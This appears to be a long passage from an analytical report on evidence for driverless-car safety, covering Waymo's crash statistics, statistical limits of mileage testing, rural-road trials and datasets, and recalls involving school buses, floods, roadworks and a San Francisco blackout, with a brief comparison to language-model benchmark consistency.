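Waymo's totals include other contexts, but nobody outside the company can separate them out. The five areas have floods, roadworks, school buses and dark streets, and Waymo's cars have presumably encountered all of them. Part of the difficulty is that the public mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust its human benchmark for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. It could still publish its own crash rates by weather and hour without a human comparison.

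Some failures never enter the figures because nobody gets hurt. The San Antonio flood would have added nothing to the injury count even if the city had been one of the five areas. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. This is fair, because police records of human drivers' crashes don't count such vehicles either. But it means the figures omit a crash in which a robotaxi stops in an odd place and makes two other cars collide.

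A record of no serious-injury crashes in one city can be weak evidence of safety. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had none in 8.6 million miles, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. But the rule of three puts the upper limit on their true rate at 0.35 per million miles, and the human rate there is 0.22. On that evidence alone, the cars could be worse than human drivers. The 87% reduction in crashes with any injury is better evidence for Atlanta because those crashes are common enough to give a more reliable estimate.

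An average reduction in crashes can hide large differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes at intersections than expected of human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Because the cars improved least on rear-end crashes, these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. Many of these may be people driving into the back of a robotaxi, but Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

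The figures also pool every version of the software that has driven without a human driver. About a fifth of the miles date from the second quarter of 2026. If a new version had driven all of those roughly 50 million miles without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be about 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. Waymo says it relies on a separate safety review before each release. It has to, because a new version accumulates these miles only after it is released.

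### Heavy tails

Waymo responds to doubts about rare situations by arguing that a fleet driving millions of miles a week encounters hard ones regularly, and that its crash rate could not be so low if it handled them badly. This is a good argument about the streets and conditions the fleet has already driven in, because the average includes unusual events there in proportion to how often they happened.

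Koopman, who has been making his heavy-tail argument since 2018, is more concerned with what happens as developers collect data and fix failures. Collecting enough data will eventually capture all the edge cases only if the same kinds keep coming back, though developers used to assume it would work regardless. In the earlier invented example, one fleet faces 100 kinds of unusual thing and the other faces ten million. If the car fails at every unfamiliar kind, and engineers permanently fix each kind after its first failure, the first fleet will almost certainly have stopped failing after 100 million miles. The second will have fixed about 1% of the kinds, and its failure rate will have fallen by about 1%.

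Both fleets failed equally often on the first day, so their average failure rates could not be used to predict which would improve. It is more useful to count the failures of a kind that nobody has seen before, and statisticians can use that count to estimate what is still unseen.

In practice, the repairs may not last either. Koopman points out that retraining sometimes fails to change the behavior and that new situations keep arising. He thinks developers need to catch only enough problems that people will accept the remaining risk, but he puts that at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

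Koopman seems too pessimistic about the places where Waymo already operates. The low injury rate there suggests that most unfamiliar situations end harmlessly, perhaps because the car slows down or stops. His evidence for a very heavy tail consists largely of incidents in the news, which can't show how much risk is left. He is more convincing about expansion, because each new city, season or type of road brings its own unusual situations, and the average from the old places does not include them.

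### Failures that happen together

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet running the same software. If one robotaxi fails on a flooded street, the next one probably will too, whereas human drivers make different mistakes from one another.

Suppose failures come in bunches of m. If a fleet drives n miles with no failures, the upper bound on the rate of bunches is 3/n. Each bunch contains m failures, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3m/n. With bunches of ten, a fleet needs ten times as many miles to support the same claim, or about 2.7 billion miles for deaths at the 2025 rate.

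Miles may be the wrong unit to count. Four million miles driven in a dry week provide no information about how cars handle floods, and a hundred cars in the same storm are closer to one trial than to a hundred. If a fleet has come through 30 severe storms without a serious failure, then by the rule of three, its chance of having one in the next storm could still be as high as 10%.

Koopman worries about a similar problem with remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle that requests help. A company can have enough staff for an ordinary day but far too few when a power cut makes many cars request help at once. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, who don't learn from strangers' crashes. A successful repair reaches every car, although it comes after the first cluster of failures.

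### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

The mileage targets above ignore anything known about a car before it went on the road. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) offer a way to count this earlier evidence in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. For example, a car may have a simple backup system, separate from its learned software, that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by conventional methods before any road test.

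Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, and then updates it with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. When a test produces few failures or none, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the answer.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The developer states a target rate ε and a probability θ that the car already meets it, along with a tiny floor below which no real car's failure rate could fall. Many priors fit those statements, and Zhao and colleagues use the one that gives the developer the least confidence after the test. For a clean record, this prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε. It puts the rest just above p, the rate that the developer wants to rule out, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After n clean miles,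 the probability that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate that RAND used and ε at a hundredth of that rate. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The first and last figures are theirs, and the middle one follows from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people (θ) | Death-free miles needed | Time for a 1% context at 4 million fleet miles a week |
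|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | about 230 years |
| 50% | 273 million | about 130 years |
| 90% | 69 million | about 33 years |

A developer with strong evidence from before the road test needs only a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while one with weak evidence needs considerably more. At a prior confidence of 95%, the formula requires no miles.

So the result depends heavily on whether the developer's prior confidence is justified, which is hardest to show in a rare context. A backup system can stop a car at a flood only if it receives a signal that the car must stop, and the car in San Antonio detected the water and drove on. Evidence from dry city streets does not justify 90% confidence about gravel. The method also assumes that miles are independent and the failure rate is constant, which Zhao and colleagues defend only as a first approximation. It reduces the number of miles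 needed when there is already good evidence of another kind, but it doesn't provide that evidence.

### The same effect in language-model scores

A language model's average score can hide both inconsistent answers and a context where the model performs poorly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without rising steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

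The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every family of similar prompts. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the share of families solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share solved consistently.

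Some of that drop comes from repetition alone, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. A low consistency score is a problem for anyone who needs the model to work every time, but it does not prove that the errors are concentrated in one context.

The breakdown by task is better evidence of that. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text. For someone who sends mainly photographs, the system may be much less reliable than its overall score suggests.

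The exam measures correctness, not safety, and its scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. Each family of questions started from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, so the questions are harder for models than randomly selected easy ones.

Language models are also much easier to test in a chosen context than cars. A tester can send a model 3,000 requests in isiZulu in an afternoon, but a car company can't produce floods on demand. If none of the requests gets a harmful answer, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, provided the requests are independent and resemble what real users write. With 300 requests, the limit is 1%. If a mostly English test includes only ten isiZulu requests and the model handles all ten safely, its failure rate in isiZulu could still be as high as 26%.

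## Rural and unpaved roads

Only five of the 78 driving datasets that Huang and colleagues surveyed explicitly cover rural areas, yet nearly a third of driving in the United States takes place there.

### Who dies on rural roads

NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports that 39,254 people died on US roads in 2024, about 1% of them in places not classified as rural or urban.

| | Rural | Urban |
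|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 21% | 79% |
| Share of miles driven | 31% | 69% |
| Share of road deaths | 41% | 58% |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.56 | 1.01 |
| Share of deaths in crashes where a vehicle left its lane or the road | 63% | 36% |
| Share of deaths in the dark that happened on unlit roads | 88% | 36% |
| Share of killed drivers who died at the scene | 67% | 50% |

Per mile traveled, rural roads are about one and a half times as deadly as urban roads, down from 2.4 times in 2015. The gap narrowed partly because the rural death rate fell by 19% and partly because the urban rate rose by 25%. The University of Iowa puts the rural share of road deaths at nearly half, which was right in 2015 but is now too high.

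Deaths per mile driven are a fairer measure of the gap between rural and urban roads than deaths per resident, which make the gap look much larger. NHTSA counts deaths by where the crash happened, so a city resident who dies on a country road counts as a rural death. Route Fifty's *Data shows rural disparities in traffic deaths* (2024) has the same weakness, because it divides each county's deaths by its population.

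Route Fifty attributes the difference partly to slow emergency response, higher speed limits and risky behaviour such as not wearing a seat belt. NHTSA's figures fit risky behaviour less well than the other two explanations. In rural fatal crashes, 72% of drivers were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, while in urban fatal crashes, 66% were on roads with limits of 50 mph or less. Seat belt use differs by only three percentage points between rural and urban areas, and alcohol-impaired driving accounts for 30% of deaths in both.

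A driverless car removes the risk of a drunk driver, but that helps about as much in town as in the country. Lane departures, often at high speed and far from a hospital, distinguish rural deaths from urban ones. To prevent these deaths, a car has to hold its position on the road and see far ahead, and both have proved difficult in public trials.

### What changes for the car

A driverless car must know its position to within half a metre to stay in its lane, according to the *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024). In a city it can use painted lines, kerbs, buildings that match a stored map, and satellite positioning, but several of these can be missing at once on a country road.

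ADS for Rural America, a University of Iowa trial, ran a shuttle bus with a safety driver along a 47-mile route. Missing lane markings were its easiest problem because the software follows a detailed map and does not look for markings. Carney (2024) explains in *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* that the shuttle could therefore drive parts of an unmarked paved road much earlier than planned. The 45 mph limit was too fast for that road's curves and blind hill, so the team added imaginary speed-limit signs to the map.

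A car that follows a map needs to know its position more precisely than ordinary satellite positioning allows, so the shuttle also used a stream of corrections. One night in May 2023, the corrected position degraded on a highway. The shuttle drifted right, crossed the edge of its lane and hit the rumble strips, and the safety driver had to steer it back twice. Many rural deaths follow this kind of lane departure. In a similar trial with vans in Ohio, the corrections also failed where hills, trees or poor mobile coverage blocked the signal.

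At higher speeds, the car has less time to react. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and the main units on the research cars described below have a range of 120 to 245 metres. An oncoming car covers that distance in 5 to 10 seconds at 55 mph, compared with 11 to 22 seconds at 25 mph. The usable range is often shorter because a distant car reflects only a few pulses. *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* (Carney, 2024) gives this as the reason the shuttle completed a left turn onto a 55 mph highway by itself on only 10 of 20 drives.

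On gravel roads, people drive down the middle to avoid the loose stones and soft edges, and when two vehicles meet, both slow down and move to the right. Carney's team copied the first habit by shifting the lane on the map about 18 inches to the left. They hoped that the software's ability to edge around obstacles would be enough for passing oncoming vehicles, but the lidar detected them so late that there was little time to move over.

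Vehicles on gravel also raise clouds of dust, which might cause false detections. When the Ohio team drove a van behind another vehicle in a snowstorm, the software detected nonexistent objects in a similar cloud of blown snow. Cars on rural roads also have to recognize road users that are uncommon in city data. Over 20 drives in 2023, the Iowa shuttle encountered 37 horse-drawn buggies and 26 pieces of farm equipment while driving itself.

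Help is also further away on rural roads. Remote assistance needs mobile coverage, so it would fail in the same places where satellite corrections do.

### What rural datasets measured

The best evidence on positioning comes from *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drove nine Canadian routes repeatedly, covering 643 km in total. On each route, they built a map from the first drive and tested whether software could locate the car on later ones, without changing the settings that developers had tuned almost entirely on suburban and industrial streets. They counted a drive as a failure if the average error along or across the road reached three metres.

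| Type of route | Drives located by lidar | Lidar error along the road | Lidar error across the road | Drives located by radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban and industrial | 13 of 13 | 3 cm | 2 cm | 13 of 13 |
| Farm | 9 of 9 | 41 cm | 4 cm | 5 of 9 |
| Forest | 1 of 3 | 37 cm | 25 cm | 3 of 3 |
| Highway, including a tunnel | 5 of 17 | 4 cm | 2 cm | 10 of 17 |

The errors are averages over successful drives only. Lisus and colleagues left their city-centre route out of this test because tall buildings had disturbed the satellite reference by up to 80 cm. The forest reference could also be off by up to 40 cm, so the forest errors in centimetres mean little. The two failed drives are better evidence, although there were only three drives.

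The farm result is more informative because the reference there was accurate to about 3 cm. With lidar, the car's position along the road was 13 times less accurate than in the suburban and industrial areas, but its position across the road was nearly as accurate. Flat fields have few landmarks to show how far the car has travelled. An error of 41 cm along the road might make a car overshoot a stop line, but it would not take the car off the road.

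Lisus and colleagues also point to vegetation, which changed a good deal in the month between their two days on the farm route. That can't be the whole explanation, because at least two of the four radar failures happened on the same afternoon as the drive that produced the map, and lidar succeeded on every farm drive. Changing surroundings had a clearer effect in the suburbs, where snowbanks raised the average error in height from 3 cm to 19 cm when the map predated a snowstorm. When both the map and the drive came from snowy days, the error was under 6 cm.

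Tunnels and elevated highways were harder than rural roads. Lidar failed on every tunnel drive and on every drive along an elevated highway, where long, repetitive walls make one stretch look much like the next. In a separate test of how well software tracks the car's movement without a map, every method passed on every rural drive, and the farm route was about as difficult as the city centre. So the software has trouble in places unlike those its developers tuned it on, and only some of these places are rural.

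Tseng, Nekrasov and colleagues (2025) address object detection in *Panoptic-CUDAL Technical Report*. They recorded six sequences on one rainy day in Cudal, a small town in New South Wales, and labelled about 14,700 lidar scans. They trained models on five of the sequences to identify what each laser point had hit, then tested them on the sixth. The score for a class is the number of points correctly given that label, as a percentage of all the points that either the model or the annotators gave it.

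One of the strongest models scored 93 for cars, 95 for vegetation and 92 for traffic signs, but only 7 for people and 9 for vehicles other than cars and trucks. Four of the six models scored zero for people. Tseng and colleagues say the models recognize most classes reliably and do not list people among the exceptions, which is far too generous. Their training data contain few points from road users of any kind, so even a developer who records in the countryside may capture very few pedestrians. The models were both trained and tested in Cudal, so their scores can't be used to judge whether the countryside is harder than a city.

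A third dataset, *CARD* (Elazab, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the road surface itself. It covers about 110 km of road in Germany and southern Italy, some of it urban, and includes potholes, speed bumps and unpaved stretches. Elazab, Neuhaus and colleagues tested how well models estimate the shape of the scene from camera images, measuring the error in height inside boxes drawn around the potholes and bumps.

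The best single-camera model was off by 5.1 cm on average, a large error for measuring a pothole. A model that compared images from two cameras was off by 2.5 cm, without training on the new roads. Further training on CARD with a standard objective barely helped the single-camera model, apparently because that objective emphasized the overall layout of the scene. When Elazab and colleagues added a penalty for errors in height, the average error fell to 3.4 cm. Collecting rare examples was therefore not enough while the training objective gave them so little weight.

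### Two trials with safety drivers

Both the Iowa and Ohio trials kept a person in the driver's seat. *Bringing Automated Driving Systems to Rural Roadways* says the Iowa project was undertaken because rural training data was scarce. The project completed 80 drives between November 2021 and May 2023, and its shuttle traveled through towns and along highways as well as on gravel.

In the ten drives of October 2022, which concentrated on unmarked and gravel roads, the safety driver took control 180 times in about 480 miles, or once every 2.7 miles. In the last 20 drives, after more work on the software and the map, the rate improved to once every 3.7 miles, with 259 takeovers in about 960 miles. The shuttle drove itself for at least 96% of every trip in both periods, so the share of automated miles is a poor measure of how often it needed a person.

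Few of the 259 takeovers were related to the road surface, and only one was for travel on gravel. The largest group (52) came when the shuttle was turning and the driver judged that approaching traffic made the turn unsafe. Another 32 were for lane changes, and 27 were for vehicles parked in the lane, because the software could not leave its lane to pass them. Neither period had a crash, but in the first, the driver intervened in two incidents of hard braking or a vehicle cutting across.

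Ohio's three vans covered 3,822 miles near the small city of Athens and drove themselves for 68.3% of that distance. They switched from automated to manual driving 726 times in 331 runs. Loss of position was a frequent cause of these switches on a narrow, hilly road with poor mobile coverage, while trouble detecting objects was more common on the route through downtown Athens. The data contain no reason for 229 of the switches, so any ranking of causes is approximate.

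These figures are a poor guide to how a leading company's car would perform in 2026. Both trials used Apollo, an open-source driving system, and the Iowa version could not reverse. Safety drivers also differ in how early they step in, and a takeover does not necessarily mean that a crash would otherwise have happened. The trials are more useful for identifying what a rural service would have to get right.

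### Is an empty road an easier road?

Rural driving may be easier because there is less traffic, and the Ohio results partly support this. The vans there had the most trouble on the route through town, and their operators were most confident on the route with the fewest people and intersections. In Iowa, the shuttle drove itself for 99% of the miles it covered on gravel.

But it met only two oncoming vehicles on gravel in the ten drives of October 2022. It passed a large truck without help. The other encounter was with a pickup on a curving hill, in glare, and the safety driver took over. Per mile, gravel looks like one of the shuttle's best roads. Per oncoming vehicle, it needed help half the time, though two encounters are too few to establish a rate. (Carney's report also counts two takeovers on gravel in one place and one in another.)

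Sparse traffic produces fewer conflicts to learn from, but it does not make each one easier to handle, and higher speeds make each one more dangerous. NHTSA's figures on human driving are consistent with this. They count deaths, so rural roads could have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and still have more deaths. Local drivers were a further difficulty on Ohio's quietest route, where they were used to exceeding the speed limit and queued up behind vans that kept to it.

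A developer who measures takeovers per mile will therefore tend to overrate a system on quiet roads. It would be better to record how the car handles each oncoming vehicle, junction and animal, and to report how many it met. A trial of this size cannot estimate the death rate, since that takes hundreds of millions of miles.

### Why services start elsewhere

Driverless trucks have gone further into the countryside than robotaxis, which serve metropolitan areas. Mogg (2026) reports in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that Aurora began regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and has since added the roughly 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. By September 2026, its trucks had driven more than half a million miles autonomously since the launch. Kodiak, another trucking company, runs some trucks with nobody at the wheel in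 the Permian Basin, a large oil-producing area.

Much of the Fort Worth to El Paso route crosses open country, so many of these miles are officially rural. But the route follows an interstate, which has marked lanes, a divided carriageway and no left turns across traffic. It lacks most of the conditions that the Iowa shuttle had trouble with, and a developer would learn little about driving on gravel from half a million miles there.

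Freight companies drive through the countryside to deliver goods elsewhere, but a rural robotaxi company has to find its passengers there. A city car that drives two miles to collect someone and then five miles with them on board earns money on 71% of its miles. A rural car that drives 15 miles to a passenger for a 15-mile trip earns money on half of them, and may then wait hours for the next passenger. Detailed maps add to the cost of each trip, because somebody has to make and maintain them for every mile of road, whether ten cars a day use it or ten thousand. The Iowa team even had to map individual parking spaces.

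Deploying driverless cars in cities first makes commercial sense, and it is safer for rural residents than sending them a system that nobody has tested on their roads, but they wait longer for any benefit. If driverless cars eventually prevented 80% of deaths on urban roads and none on rural ones, total US road deaths would fall by 47% from 2024 levels, and the rural share would rise from 41% to 76%.

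People who can't drive have the most to gain from an automated vehicle service and few alternatives if it never comes. The Iowa project recruited riders over 65 and younger adults with impaired mobility or sight. Of the 20 riders in the October 2022 drives, 45% said before the ride that they would trust a highly automated vehicle on gravel, and 80% said so after riding on it. But all 20 had a driving licence and access to a car, so their answers are weak evidence about people who have neither.

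## Driverless cars at school buses, floods, roadworks and a blackout

The safety drivers in Iowa and Ohio could take over before a mistake caused harm. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do this, so its mistakes can affect other traffic. If a mistake reveals a safety defect, Waymo files a recall with NHTSA that describes what the cars did and how the company will fix the defect. The fix is usually new software or a new limit on where the cars may go, so the cars don't have to be taken to a garage.

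Three of these recalls and a power cut in San Francisco show several ways that testing can fail to catch problems in rare contexts. Waymo had prepared for school buses, floods, roadworks and dead traffic lights, but its cars still got into trouble with them.

### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then moved off too early.

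NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a conflict between two rules, one requiring the car to wait for a school bus and the other requiring it to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The rules had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to clear the way.

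Engineers call this a regression, meaning that an update makes a system worse at something it used to do properly. They usually guard against regressions by rerunning old tests on every new version, but that works only if the tests include the situation the update affected. Here the engineers had changed the prediction software, and the mistake appeared in the car's decision about when to yield. A test of the new predictions alone could have missed it, as could a school-bus test that ended as soon as the car stopped. The filing does not describe the tests the release had passed.

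Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its own monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In the incident that concerned the agency, a car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it, according to NHTSA's information request to Waymo.

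That same month, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. The company sent out a hotfix, an urgent update outside its normal release schedule, between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In the eight weeks between the first known case and the last repair, Waymo received 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and had no collisions.

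The hotfix did not end the incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later one in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, in clear, dry weather, a school bus stopped on a 35 mph street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

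Five human drivers passed the same bus. Three did so before the Waymo car had sent its question, and one had been waiting behind the car and followed it past the bus. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the December recall. The comparison with human drivers is fair and may well favour Waymo. Investigators chose the Austin bus because a robotaxi had passed it, though, so that case can't show whether robotaxis pass buses less often than people do. Calculating a rate would require a count of all the buses that robotaxis and people met, including those where everyone stopped.

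In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the hotfix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the hotfix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

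The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the hotfix was complete, whereas NHTSA's first investigation stayed open for almost a year afterwards, including roughly nine months of term time. If the monthly number of incidents had fallen by three quarters, those nine months would still have produced more of them than the first two. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't work out the real change. A query is also not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

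Even on the most favourable interpretation, though, the hotfix removed only one of the causes of the behaviour. Another was the remote assistant's wrong answer, which had nothing to do with predictions about priority vehicles, and rerunning the October cases would not have exposed it.

### A flood the car detected

The San Antonio car detected the water and slowed down, so it would have passed a test of perception alone. It failed in choosing how to respond to the hazard.

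Waymo limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where a car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so NHTSA's record of it doesn't point to a recent update as the school-bus filing does. The weakness had apparently existed for four years before a flood on a fast road revealed it. The exclusion of slower streets suggests that the cars either stopped for floods there or drove slowly enough for Waymo to accept the risk.

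Waymo has published no cause, but a careful engineer could easily get this wrong. Stopping in a 40 mph lane is dangerous because another driver may run into the back of the car, and most water on roads is shallow. Let q be the probability that the water is too deep, D the expected harm from driving into deep water, and S the expected harm from stopping. If we ignore the small harm from driving through a puddle, the car should stop when q × D is greater than S. With invented values of 100 for D and 2 for S, it should stop whenever q is above 2%. If the software's data contained too few floods, so that its estimate of q came mostly from puddles, it could put q at 1% in a real flood and drive on. It would have made a terrible choice despite detecting the water correctly and weighing the risks reasonably.

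Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days after the incident. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA lists the permanent remedy as still under development and asks for an amended report once it is ready. Stopped cars can block traffic, as they did in San Francisco's November storm, which is especially serious if an ambulance is behind them. A rule that cars must always stop for water would therefore be easy to write but would create other risks.

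### Roadworks

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and by the following spring its cars were driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 such cases in April and May. More followed in the autumn, after a software update.

| Dates in 2026 | Where | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | 6 | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures |
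| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated its software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | US freeways | 11 | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere |

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones closing off a lane where construction was under way. The filing lists two causes for the Bay Area entries, a failure to recognise the works and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It joins them with "and/or", so it's unclear how many of the seven cars detected the cones and drove through anyway.

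A simplified example shows how a car can do that. Driving software commonly compares many possible paths, adds up penalties for the hazards on each and picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty is 10 for crossing a line of cones and 12 for staying close to a merging lorry. In a test with cones and no lorry, the car keeps out of the closed lane. In a test with a lorry and no cones, it correctly moves over to make room. With both present, it moves over through the cones. The car can pass both separate tests even though it ranks the two hazards wrongly, so a catalogue of test scenarios would have to include the combination to reveal the error.

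One passenger's account fits this explanation. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, saying it "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. This is only his impression, and it doesn't show which factors affected the software's decisions.

All 13 of the spring entries fell on three days, with one on the first, five on the second and seven on the third. Cars that share software tend to fail together, and here they averaged more than four failures on each day that had any. When failures cluster this much, a fleet needs over four times as many failure-free miles to support a given safety claim as it would if failures were independent.

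In a shared fleet, a car that discovers a closure could in principle warn the others away, but only if it recognises the roadworks. Otherwise the warning has to come from a person who notices the first car enter, or from a list of planned closures. Waymo's remedy in June included changes to identify planned works better and to make more remote assistance available to a car that had entered a work zone. The new software also ranked roadworks higher among freeway hazards and slowed the car if it might be in a work zone.

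Three Waymo cars still entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day in San Francisco, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November and called its driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to the public. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year.

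Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

Waymo's defence is that nobody was hurt. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries in the spring, and Waymo says the same of the autumn. This is some reassurance, since the cars could evidently still avoid obstacles after entering the wrong lane, but it is weak evidence about the danger to road workers. With no injuries in 24 incidents, the chance of an injury per incident could still be as high as 12%, even if all the incidents were independent, and many were not.

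The June update may have helped, but the autumn incidents show that it did not solve the problem. Waymo would need to publish its freeway miles and the number of work zones its cars passed correctly before anyone could tell whether the incident rate fell between spring and autumn.

### The blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

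Occasionally, though, a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and resumed service a day later.

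Requests for remote assistance wait in a queue, which keeps growing while they arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose ten assistants each need a minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. On an ordinary day, 300 requests an hour arrive, independently of one another. More than ten requests then arrive in only about 1.4% of minutes, and the assistants soon catch up. An analyst who looked at a year of such days would conclude that the team had more than enough staff.

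In a blackout the requests rise to 900 an hour. The backlog grows by 300 every hour, so a car that asks for help two hours into the outage has 600 requests ahead of it and waits an hour. These numbers are invented, because Waymo's account does not say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted. But any team sized for independent requests can fall behind in this way when many cars ask for help at once, even if each car works correctly. A test of one car at one dark signal, with an assistant ready to answer, would not reveal this problem.

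Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests from what he has seen in the wider industry that delays can spiral further if a company has no good system for sorting and reassigning requests, though he is speculating about whether this happened in the outage. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, an assistant may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software handles each car separately.

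Smith also thinks that if a car waiting for advice pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 might describe it better than Level 4. The classification matters because a company that relied on its assistants as a Level 3 car relies on its driver would have to guarantee that an assistant was always free.

To reduce requests for remote help, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example above, halving requests from 900 an hour to 450 would eliminate the backlog. The alternative is to keep spare assistants for emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup for remote operations. She and Koopman want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size.

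Koopman worries more about an earthquake. In December the assistants could still reach at least some of the cars. Smith observes that if a disaster also brought down the mobile networks, the cars could get no remote help unless the company had another way to communicate with them.

### How far a remote human can help

The San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus incident place conflicting demands on the design of remote assistance. During the blackout, the cars requested help too often. In Austin, the car was right to stop and had good reason to request help, but the human responded incorrectly. Requesting help less often shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the software when its confidence is lowest.

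During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some dark intersections, where a car that crosses more decisively could be a hazard if it doesn't follow their directions well. Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 concerns that task. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

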